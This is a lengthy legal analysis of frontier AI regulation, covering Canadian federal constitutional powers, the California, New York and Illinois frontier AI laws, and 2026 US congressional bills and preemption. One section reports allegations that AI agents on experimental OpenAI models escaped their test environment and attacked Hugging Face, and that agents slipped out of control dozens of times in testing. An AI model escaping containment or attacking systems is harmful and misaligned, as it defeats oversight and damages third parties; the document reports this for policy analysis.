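Finally, the court would weigh the intrusion on the provinces. The Supreme Court of Canada warned in 2021 that federal power must not be used in a way that "effectively eviscerates provincial power".

A narrow AI floor should pass this part of the test more easily than carbon pricing did. The carbon price affected every driver and most factories, and overrode choices that Alberta and Saskatchewan had made about industries central to their economies. An AI floor would apply to a few developers. Provinces would keep control over AI in schools, hospitals and workplaces, and could set stricter safety rules.

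The intrusion would grow if the federal regulator controlled how people could use a model after release. For example, a ban on medical advice from frontier models would affect how provinces run their health systems. Parliament would be wise to leave such rules out, especially after the Court's 2023 ruling on the Impact Assessment Act.

### Foreign developers

The most serious objection is that Canada trains few frontier models. Its best-known developer, Cohere, is much smaller than the leading American companies. If nearly every dangerous model comes from California or China, Alberta's failure to regulate developers adds very little to the risk in Ontario, so it is hard to argue that one province's absence would jeopardize the scheme.

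Chief Justice Wagner rejected a similar argument about carbon in 2021, but every province has measurable emissions, whereas a province with no frontier developer contributes nothing to the risk from training frontier models.

The federal government could make two replies. The first is that Parliament can act before an industry arrives. It passed the Atomic Energy Control Act in 1946, and an Ontario court accepted atomic energy as a matter of national concern in 1956, six years before the country's first nuclear power station began supplying electricity. But Canada already had research reactors and uranium mines by then, so the risk was less hypothetical.

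The other reply is that the law could cover releasing a model in Canada or running it in a Canadian data centre, wherever the company trained it. Without a federal law, a foreign developer could avoid strict provinces by hosting its model in a lax one. This reply is more persuasive, although it would not help with a model that someone downloads from a foreign website. A court might well accept the narrow subject today, but the case would be much stronger if a large developer began training in Canada.

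### The criminal law power

Parliament can also use its power over criminal law, which does not require it to prove that the provinces are unable to act. A valid criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a public purpose such as security or health.

The Supreme Court has read the list of purposes broadly. In *R v Hydro-Québec* (1997), prosecutors accused Quebec's electricity company of releasing PCBs, which are toxic chemicals, into a river. A federal order limited such releases to one gram a day. The company argued that the order was ordinary regulation, but the Court upheld the underlying law by 5 to 4. Justice Gérard La Forest held that protecting the environment is a proper purpose of criminal law. He had dissented in *Crown Zellerbach*, and he now preferred the criminal law power partly because it does not stop provinces from regulating the same pollution.

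The law in *Hydro-Québec* let cabinet exempt a province that had equivalent rules. Two of the dissenting judges, Antonio Lamer and Frank Iacobucci, saw this as a sign that the law was not really criminal, since provinces cannot pass criminal laws. Because the majority upheld the law anyway, Parliament has a precedent for combining criminal law with an opt-out. Governments have also used the opt-out. Under one agreement, Nova Scotia's own emissions limits replaced the federal rules for coal-fired power stations.

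In *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), the Court upheld, by 5 to 4, a federal ban on requiring people to take a genetic test or disclose test results to get a contract or service. Quebec had argued that the ban was really about contracts and insurance, which are provincial subjects. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for three of the five, said that Parliament needs only a "reasoned apprehension of harm" to a public interest that criminal law protects. The evidence on cyberattacks would easily meet that standard, and the evidence on biological weapons probably would too.

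Parliament could therefore make it a crime to release a frontier model without testing it for specified dangers, or to conceal a serious accident for more than 72 hours. Detailed licensing would be legally riskier. The Court upheld gun licences in 2000 as part of a law against the misuse of dangerous weapons, but in 2010 it struck down much of a federal licensing scheme for fertility treatment because the scheme regulated ordinary medical practice. An AI licence that dealt only with catastrophic risk would resemble the gun licences, but one that also set conditions on accuracy, bias or customer service would look more like the fertility scheme.

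Criminal law also suits clear duties better than ones that require judgment. A prosecutor could much more easily prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company missed a deadline than that its plan for containing a model was inadequate. Parliament could have a regulator set precise requirements and make it an offence to break them, as it did for toxic chemicals.

### Trade and the securities references

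Parliament's power over trade and commerce has two branches. Administrative Law Matters' *Regulatory Authority in Canada* explains that one covers international and interprovincial trade, and the other covers general trade that affects the whole country.

The international and interprovincial trade branch is useful for regulating foreign developers. In *Caloil v Canada* (1971), the Supreme Court let the federal government control where an importer could sell foreign gasoline within Canada. By analogy, Parliament could set safety conditions for a foreign company that offers its model to Canadians. This power would not clearly cover a model that a company trains and uses inside one province.

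Under the general trade branch, the Court looks for a regulatory scheme that an agency oversees and that concerns trade as a whole, not one industry. The provinces must also be unable to enact the scheme themselves, and leaving out a province must jeopardize it. Wagner drew on these last two requirements when he rewrote the national concern test. The general trade branch has a long and discouraging history in securities law, which governs how companies sell shares and other investments to the public.

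Each province and territory has its own securities regulator. In 2010 the federal government drafted a law to create a single national regulator, which provinces could choose to join, and asked the Supreme Court whether the law was constitutional. In *Reference re Securities Act* (2011), the Court unanimously held that it was not. The law would have put the everyday regulation of dealers and investments, which provinces had run for decades, under federal control. The opt-in also weakened the federal government's claim that the scheme needed every province to take part.

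The judges accepted that Parliament could pass a narrower law to address systemic risk, meaning the danger that one failure spreads through the financial system, and to collect data nationally. The federal government then worked with British Columbia and Ontario to design a cooperative system. Each participating province would pass the same model law on everyday regulation and delegate its enforcement to a shared regulator. A separate federal act would address systemic risk nationwide, including in provinces that did not join.

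Quebec challenged the plan, and its court of appeal ruled largely in the province's favour. In *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Provinces could join because each legislature remained free to reject the model law or change it later. The federal act was valid under the general branch because it was limited to risks that could seriously damage the Canadian economy.

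By 2019, six provinces and Yukon had joined, but Quebec and Alberta never did. The organization that was setting up the shared regulator closed in March 2021, and Parliament never passed the systemic-risk act. The provinces kept their own regulators, most of which let a company approved in one province raise money in the others.

The 2018 ruling offers a useful model for AI, in which provinces would regulate ordinary uses and Parliament would deal with the few risks that could harm the whole country. A national duty to report accidents also resembles the data collection that the Court accepted in 2011. But the systemic-risk act protected the economy, while a frontier AI law would mainly protect lives. A province could also argue that the AI law regulates a single industry. The federal government could answer that frontier models now support work in most industries, which would help its case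 under the trade power but make it harder to present frontier safety as a narrow subject under national concern.

Ottawa tied its systemic-risk law to a scheme that depended on provincial cooperation. When the project was abandoned, Ottawa was left with neither, although the Court had confirmed that it could pass the federal law. For AI, Parliament should therefore pass the federal minimum first and negotiate a shared regulator afterwards.

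### The strongest basis

The powers could support the following parts of a frontier AI law.

| Power | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Bans on unsafe releases, with penalties for hiding accidents | Riskier for broad licensing |
| International and interprovincial trade | Conditions on foreign models offered in Canada | May miss activity inside one province |
| General trade | Rules on risks to the whole economy | Safety rules for one industry may not qualify |
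| National concern | A full backstop, with a regulator that sets and updates standards | Must prove provincial inability and grave harm |

Criminal law is the strongest basis for a first statute because the federal government would not have to predict what a lax province might do and could rely on less certain evidence of harm. *Hydro-Québec* also supports an exemption for provinces with equivalent rules. The trade power would help support rules on foreign companies.

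The national concern doctrine suits a more ambitious scheme, in which a regulator judges whether each developer's precautions are adequate and can change the standards as models improve. The argument for relying on the doctrine is stronger than Pelletier thought in 2023, provided that Parliament limits the subject to catastrophic risks from frontier models. But it remains a less secure constitutional basis than criminal law as long as most of those models come from abroad.

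Parliament should expect a challenge whichever power it uses. Quebec's government brought the cases on fertility treatment, genetic testing and the cooperative securities system. The federal government could ask the Supreme Court for an opinion before Parliament passes the law, but in the first securities case it waited about 19 months for one. It would do better to have Parliament pass a narrow law and defend it while it is in force, as it did with carbon pricing.

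## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

A US federal backstop for frontier AI would have three state laws to assess. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. No Canadian province has a frontier AI law yet.

### How the three laws converged

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE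 Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and replaced the original text with one that follows California's, often word for word.

Illinois used much of the same text and added independent audits. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required such audits every year from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement before passing the bill. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

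### What developers must do

All three laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

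Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft and decide whether to release them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

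The states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes precise and ambitious promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
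| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

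Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety and no financial stake in the company. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the report to assess the company's internal controls in detail. This assessment could expose a company that ignores its own framework, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework would keep the public safe.

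The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, whereas the European Union can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing these fines.

### A cyberattack the reporting rules might miss

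In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November.

The attack may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, even though most people would call it a serious AI incident. The three state laws define the term as the same four kinds of event. Two of them, the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If nobody was hurt and the losses were smaller, OpenAI probably had to report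 the attack only if it fit the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A shorter deadline would not have solved the problem either, because a reporting deadline starts only once a developer notices that something has gone wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

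California brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks a court order as well as penalties, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed the models without adequate safeguards and then obstructed its investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state as alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that California also alleges the company told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

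If these allegations are true, California knew that dozens of incidents had happened but could not find out much about them. A federal floor should therefore require reports of near misses and let the regulator inspect developers' records. The wording of preemption also matters, because if Congress displaced every state law "related to" frontier AI, it might stop lawsuits like this one as well as SB 53.

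### A national minimum in practice

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". Developers offer the same models across the country, so they have little reason to write one safety framework for Illinois and a weaker one for Ohio. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the Illinois law reaches effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

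The strictest state tends to set the standard. From January, a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason not to send the same report to California. From 2028, anyone in the country will be able to read the audits that Illinois requires.

People in other states get only part of the benefit of these laws. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries. Ohio's government, for example, would learn the details only if someone chose to pass them on, and its attorney general can't enforce any of these laws. Federal minimum rules could give every state access to the reports and, if Congress wished, a right to sue.

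State laws can also miss models that a company uses only internally. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that a company trained and used only in Texas, however dangerous the model was. California's definition of a frontier developer has no such limit, although a court might well require some connection to the state.

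### When federal rules can replace state ones

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services decide whether a federal rule is good enough to replace the state's own rule on incident reports. This reverses the usual equivalence test, in which the federal government judges state rules.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The California office could approve the federal rule if it was meant to address catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements were "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, even if it required no report to California. A developer could then tell the office that it intended to follow the federal rule, and California would treat the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty for as long as it followed that rule.

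California would keep some control. A developer that chose the federal rule and then missed the federal deadline would violate California law, so the state's attorney general could seek a penalty even if federal officials did nothing. If the Commerce Department later extended its deadline to 60 days, the California office would have to withdraw its approval. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, also lets the office approve federal guidance, which is normally voluntary. The guidance would then be binding under California law on any developer that opted to follow it.

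New York's clause is nearly identical, except that developers must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government. This is a sensible addition, because California, which lacks this requirement, could end up not learning about incidents at companies based there.

Illinois has the broadest clause allowing federal rules to replace state ones. In California and New York, a federal rule can replace only the duty to report incidents, and officials "may" approve one but are not required to. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency "shall" approve federal rules that qualify, and a developer that follows them can satisfy the whole Act. But the federal rules must also require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's, so a federal law without audits would not replace any of the Illinois requirements, including the 72-hour deadline.

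The same federal rule could therefore pass in one state and fail in another.

| Federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour reports and annual audits | May accept | May accept | Must accept, if the rest is equivalent |
| 72-hour reports, no audits | May accept | May accept | Cannot accept |
| 10-day reports, no audits | May accept | Probably cannot accept | Cannot accept |
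| 60-day reports, no audits | Cannot accept | Cannot accept | Cannot accept |

Under another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could meet the duty to have a safety plan by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements drawn up under the EU's AI Act, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

These clauses give Congress a way to reduce duplication without preempting state laws. If it passed a strong enough reporting rule, developers could file one report that met both federal and state requirements. But the clauses work only while Congress leaves the state laws in place. California cannot use its equivalence test to resist a federal statute that preempts SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

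California and Illinois both limit local regulation of frontier AI. Illinois bars its cities from regulating frontier models, and California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how developers manage catastrophic risk. Both states evidently accept the argument for a single rule within their borders.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The moratorium on state AI laws reached the Senate in June 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. Senators turned it into a condition on new federal money for broadband. Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then worked out a five-year version with exceptions for laws on matters such as child safety. Blackburn later withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That fall, Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to revive it in the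 annual defense bill but did not succeed.

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. It told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and deny some broadband funds to the states that had them, and it required other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state rules.

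The order does not itself preempt any state law. *From Transparency to Oversight*, an analysis on the legal site JD Supra, advised companies to assume the California and New York requirements remained fully in effect. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

A state that lost broadband money because of its AI laws would have a good argument that the president could not impose the funding condition alone, because the power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress. Congress did not require states to give up AI laws when it created the main broadband program in 2021, and the Senate rejected such a condition almost unanimously in 2025. A court is unlikely to find the condition coercive, because broadband grants are a much smaller part of a state's budget than Medicaid.

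In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law that would preempt burdensome state AI rules. States could no longer regulate how companies develop AI, though they could still protect children and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. Such a law would override much of SB 53 and its counterparts.

Early lawsuits challenged other kinds of state AI law. The developer xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Neither case directly tests a state's power to require safety frameworks or incident reports.

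Developers could also argue that the frontier laws violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. The argument is weaker against safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests and protects its product and so are closer to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow. It is weaker still against incident reports, which are confidential.

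### Whether one state may set training rules

Lawfare's argument that one state's training rules apply in practice to every state can also be made as a constitutional objection. Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has not legislated, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer in Texas could argue that a California training rule violates this limit by governing what the company does in Texas.

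The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint about California's pork law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The pork producers admitted that the law treated California farmers the same way, but argued a state may not control business beyond its borders.

All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many state laws have such effects, and that the dormant Commerce Clause mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses. The three frontier AI laws do not favor in-state businesses, since they apply the same way to a developer in San Francisco and one in Seattle.

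The producers also relied on a 1970 case that lets courts strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument 5 to 4, and the majority did not agree on why. Some thought judges could not weigh higher pork prices against the humane treatment of animals, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts may weigh burdens against benefits, so a company could try the argument again.

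A claim that the current state laws burden interstate commerce too heavily would probably fail. The laws require companies to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. Their benefits are also easier to weigh than those of the California pork law in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, because they aim to protect residents from physical harm.

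A state rule on training would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because a developer can't follow it for one state alone. But a court would have to weigh the rule's burden against the danger to people in the state, and a requirement to run a cheap test that might prevent a mass-casualty attack should survive.

State training rules would be most vulnerable to legal challenge if two states imposed incompatible requirements. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and drivers would have had to stop and change them between the two states. A developer facing conflicting training rules could make a similar argument. However, Justice Gorsuch treated the transport cases as a special group, so it is unclear whether the precedent would help an AI company.

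Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily, but it must do so explicitly. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving a state's existing powers over electricity did not let New Hampshire keep cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents. An ordinary savings clause in a federal AI law might therefore protect stricter state rules from preemption but leave them open to a Commerce Clause challenge. If Congress wants to let states set stricter training rules, it should expressly authorize those rules even where they affect developers in other states.

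## The frontier AI bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None of the bills on frontier AI has become law. Between June and December 2026, the leading proposals shifted from blocking state laws to keeping the stronger ones. None of these proposals is a federal backstop, because their rules would apply in every state, including those with good rules of their own.

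### The June draft

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. According to LawAI, he persuaded Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On June 4 the two released a long discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

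Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed outside auditors to review them twice a year. The audit requirement would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

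The draft was therefore a temporary ceiling on rules about development. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that states could still have enforced both general laws and rules that apply after a company releases a model. The law firm thought the clause could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not preempt them. DLA Piper's reading is safer for a state to plan around, because a safety framework describes how a company tests and protects a model before release, and a developer could plausibly argue that a law requiring one regulates development.

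The line between development and use is hard to draw in other cases too, as the think tank American Action Forum pointed out in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A state that bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm is regulating a product in use, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply.

Supporters argued that nationally consistent standards would help innovation. Most of the criticism concerned preemption. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft would turn the existing floor "into a federal ceiling". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Roll Call reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption.

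Some Democrats in Congress rejected the draft outright. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, who include Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. LawAI's commentary was more favourable, concluding that Congress should not pass the draft as written but that a version with narrower preemption would be a good first step.

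The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in comments on a separate blueprint for federal rules, warned that preempting state laws before the federal system is ready could leave a period with no working state or federal rules. Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill becomes law, but officials would need years to develop methods for testing models and to certify enough assessors.

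### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. An online forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called this fast for Congress on any subject. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place heavier duties on bigger companies.

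| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Have a licensed assessor judge its precautions at least every six months |

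The top tier goes beyond the state laws. An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The federal assessor would also judge whether the framework and other precautions were good enough. The bill defines them as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very open, and two assessors could easily disagree about a new model's benefits.

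If the assessor recommended a fix, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill sets a penalty for failing to answer but none for giving an inadequate answer.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

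The bill also defines reportable incidents more broadly than the state laws do. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model, while the state laws count a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have met the federal definition if the experimental OpenAI models were above the compute threshold.

### What the July bill would stop states from doing

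Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, undergoing outside audits or assessments, and reporting incidents to governments. These are the main subjects of the three existing state laws. Unlike the June draft's preemption, this ban has no end date.

States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. They could also regulate how people use AI, protect children from it and decide which systems their own agencies buy.

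The bill does not define "new", and whether existing state laws survive depends on what that word means. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, California, New York and Illinois would keep their current laws but could not strengthen them, and Ohio could not copy them. This would resemble the cut-off date in California's vehicle waiver.

"New" might instead mean any obligation that federal law doesn't already impose. A state could then repeat the federal rules but not add to them. Illinois, for example, could no longer require audits of some medium-sized companies that the federal bill exempts from them, such as a developer with annual revenue of $600 million that had spent $800 million on AI over three years. The wording supports either reading, so unless Congress defined the term, developers and states would have to litigate its meaning.

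Preemption would also cover more developers than the federal duties. The bill requires reports only from developers above the compute threshold, but section 9 refers to any "AI model" and protects anyone who builds one. If a company produced a dangerous model with less computing power, it would have no federal duty to report an incident, and a state could not impose one.

This gap could grow as smaller models improve, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Bullock's principle that preemption should match the federal policy replacing state law would rule out the gap. The drafters could close it by limiting section 9 to models that the federal duties cover.

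The timing problem also remains. The ban on new state rules would start as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and complete a first audit. The assessments of the largest companies would begin up to a year after the government licensed an assessor with room to take them on. Existing state laws would give people some protection in the meantime if they survived; otherwise, the Institute for Security and Technology's warning would apply.

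Section 9 does not expressly bar some of the most intrusive state rules. A state could not make developers register or obtain approval before release, because the section on audits covers those requirements. But none of the three areas appears to cover a ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, like the one New York dropped from the RAISE Act, or a rule on how to protect a model from theft. A developer would probably argue that such rules interfere with the federal scheme, and courts sometimes accept that argument even when a statute does not mention the rule.

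The July bill sets a federal ceiling on requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. It leaves states some room to regulate safety directly, though how much is unclear.

The narrower preemption won support from several groups. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which favours binding rules for frontier models, called it the best proposal so far, according to a release from Lori Trahan's office. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes this quickly, and that a competitive market of accountable assessors would work better. However, the bill would weaken one of the usual ways of holding assessors accountable by making them immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, though they could still lose their licences.

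### The opt-in for state attorneys general

Both the June draft and the July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to a role in enforcement. Under the July bill, those who opted in would receive the incident reports that developers send to the Commerce Department and the assessments of the largest companies. They could also ask the department to review a redaction they thought was too broad. Ohio's attorney general, who gets none of the confidential reports under the three state laws, could get the federal ones by opting in.

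An attorney general who had joined could sue a developer under federal law even if the state had no AI law. Suppose a developer took ten days to report the theft of a model, a week longer than the rule allows. Ohio would normally have to notify federal officials first and give them a copy of its complaint. It could then ask a court to order the company to comply and to pay up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

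Ohio could not sue while a US Justice Department case over the same violation was pending. If the department sued after Ohio did, Ohio's case would stop. Ohio could resume it if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

This prevents a company from facing several trials over one late report. But it also lets a federal administration that favours a developer take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply. Congress could reduce the danger by letting the state take part in the federal case and object to a settlement.

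The opt-in would be most useful when federal officials lack the staff or the will to act, because fifty attorneys general are harder to lobby than one. But it would give states no say over the rules. Ohio could enforce the 72-hour deadline but could not use the opt-in to set a 24-hour one. It also could not enforce an emergency order, which the bill leaves to the US Attorney General.

### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

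In early September, senators from both parties were preparing their own AI safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A few days later, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The Senate draft that Stan described that month would have allowed the federal government to block models and would have overridden state laws. It would also have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. The draft's federal rules were stronger than the July bill's, but it would also have limited state regulation more broadly. If a future administration chose not to block models or enforce the duty, states could do little to make up for it.

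A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked for mandatory safety standards written by the government, independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

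In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would forestall stronger regulation. He also argued that the draft might make it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous release.

A federal statute can have that effect without preempting any state law if it restricts what the federal government itself may do. One clause of the July FRONTIER Act made formal emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would protect developers against arbitrary orders, but a president who found the procedure too slow would have no lawful alternative.

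### Three bills that keep stronger state laws

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues called this a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they would give it different powers.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organizations to test models. In September, Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote that legislation was necessary to require them at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

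The third is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

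The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal center set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

They see delay as the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could halt models in an emergency almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. The delay would do less damage under this draft than under one that blocked state laws, because the three state laws would stay in force while federal officials prepared.

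All three December bills are floors. The proposals would treat a state that wanted a 24-hour deadline for reporting accidents quite differently.

| Proposal | Design | Could a state adopt a 24-hour rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Ceiling on development rules for three years | Doubtful until the ban expired |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Ceiling in three areas, without an end date | No |
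| Senate draft, September | Ceiling | No, if the override covered reporting |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December | Floor | Yes |
| MONITOR Act, December | Floor | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Floor | Yes |

A clause that preserves "stronger" state laws can still cause disputes because, as with an equivalence test, someone has to compare each state law with the federal rules. Congress could avoid the comparison by preserving every state rule that a developer can follow without breaking a federal rule.

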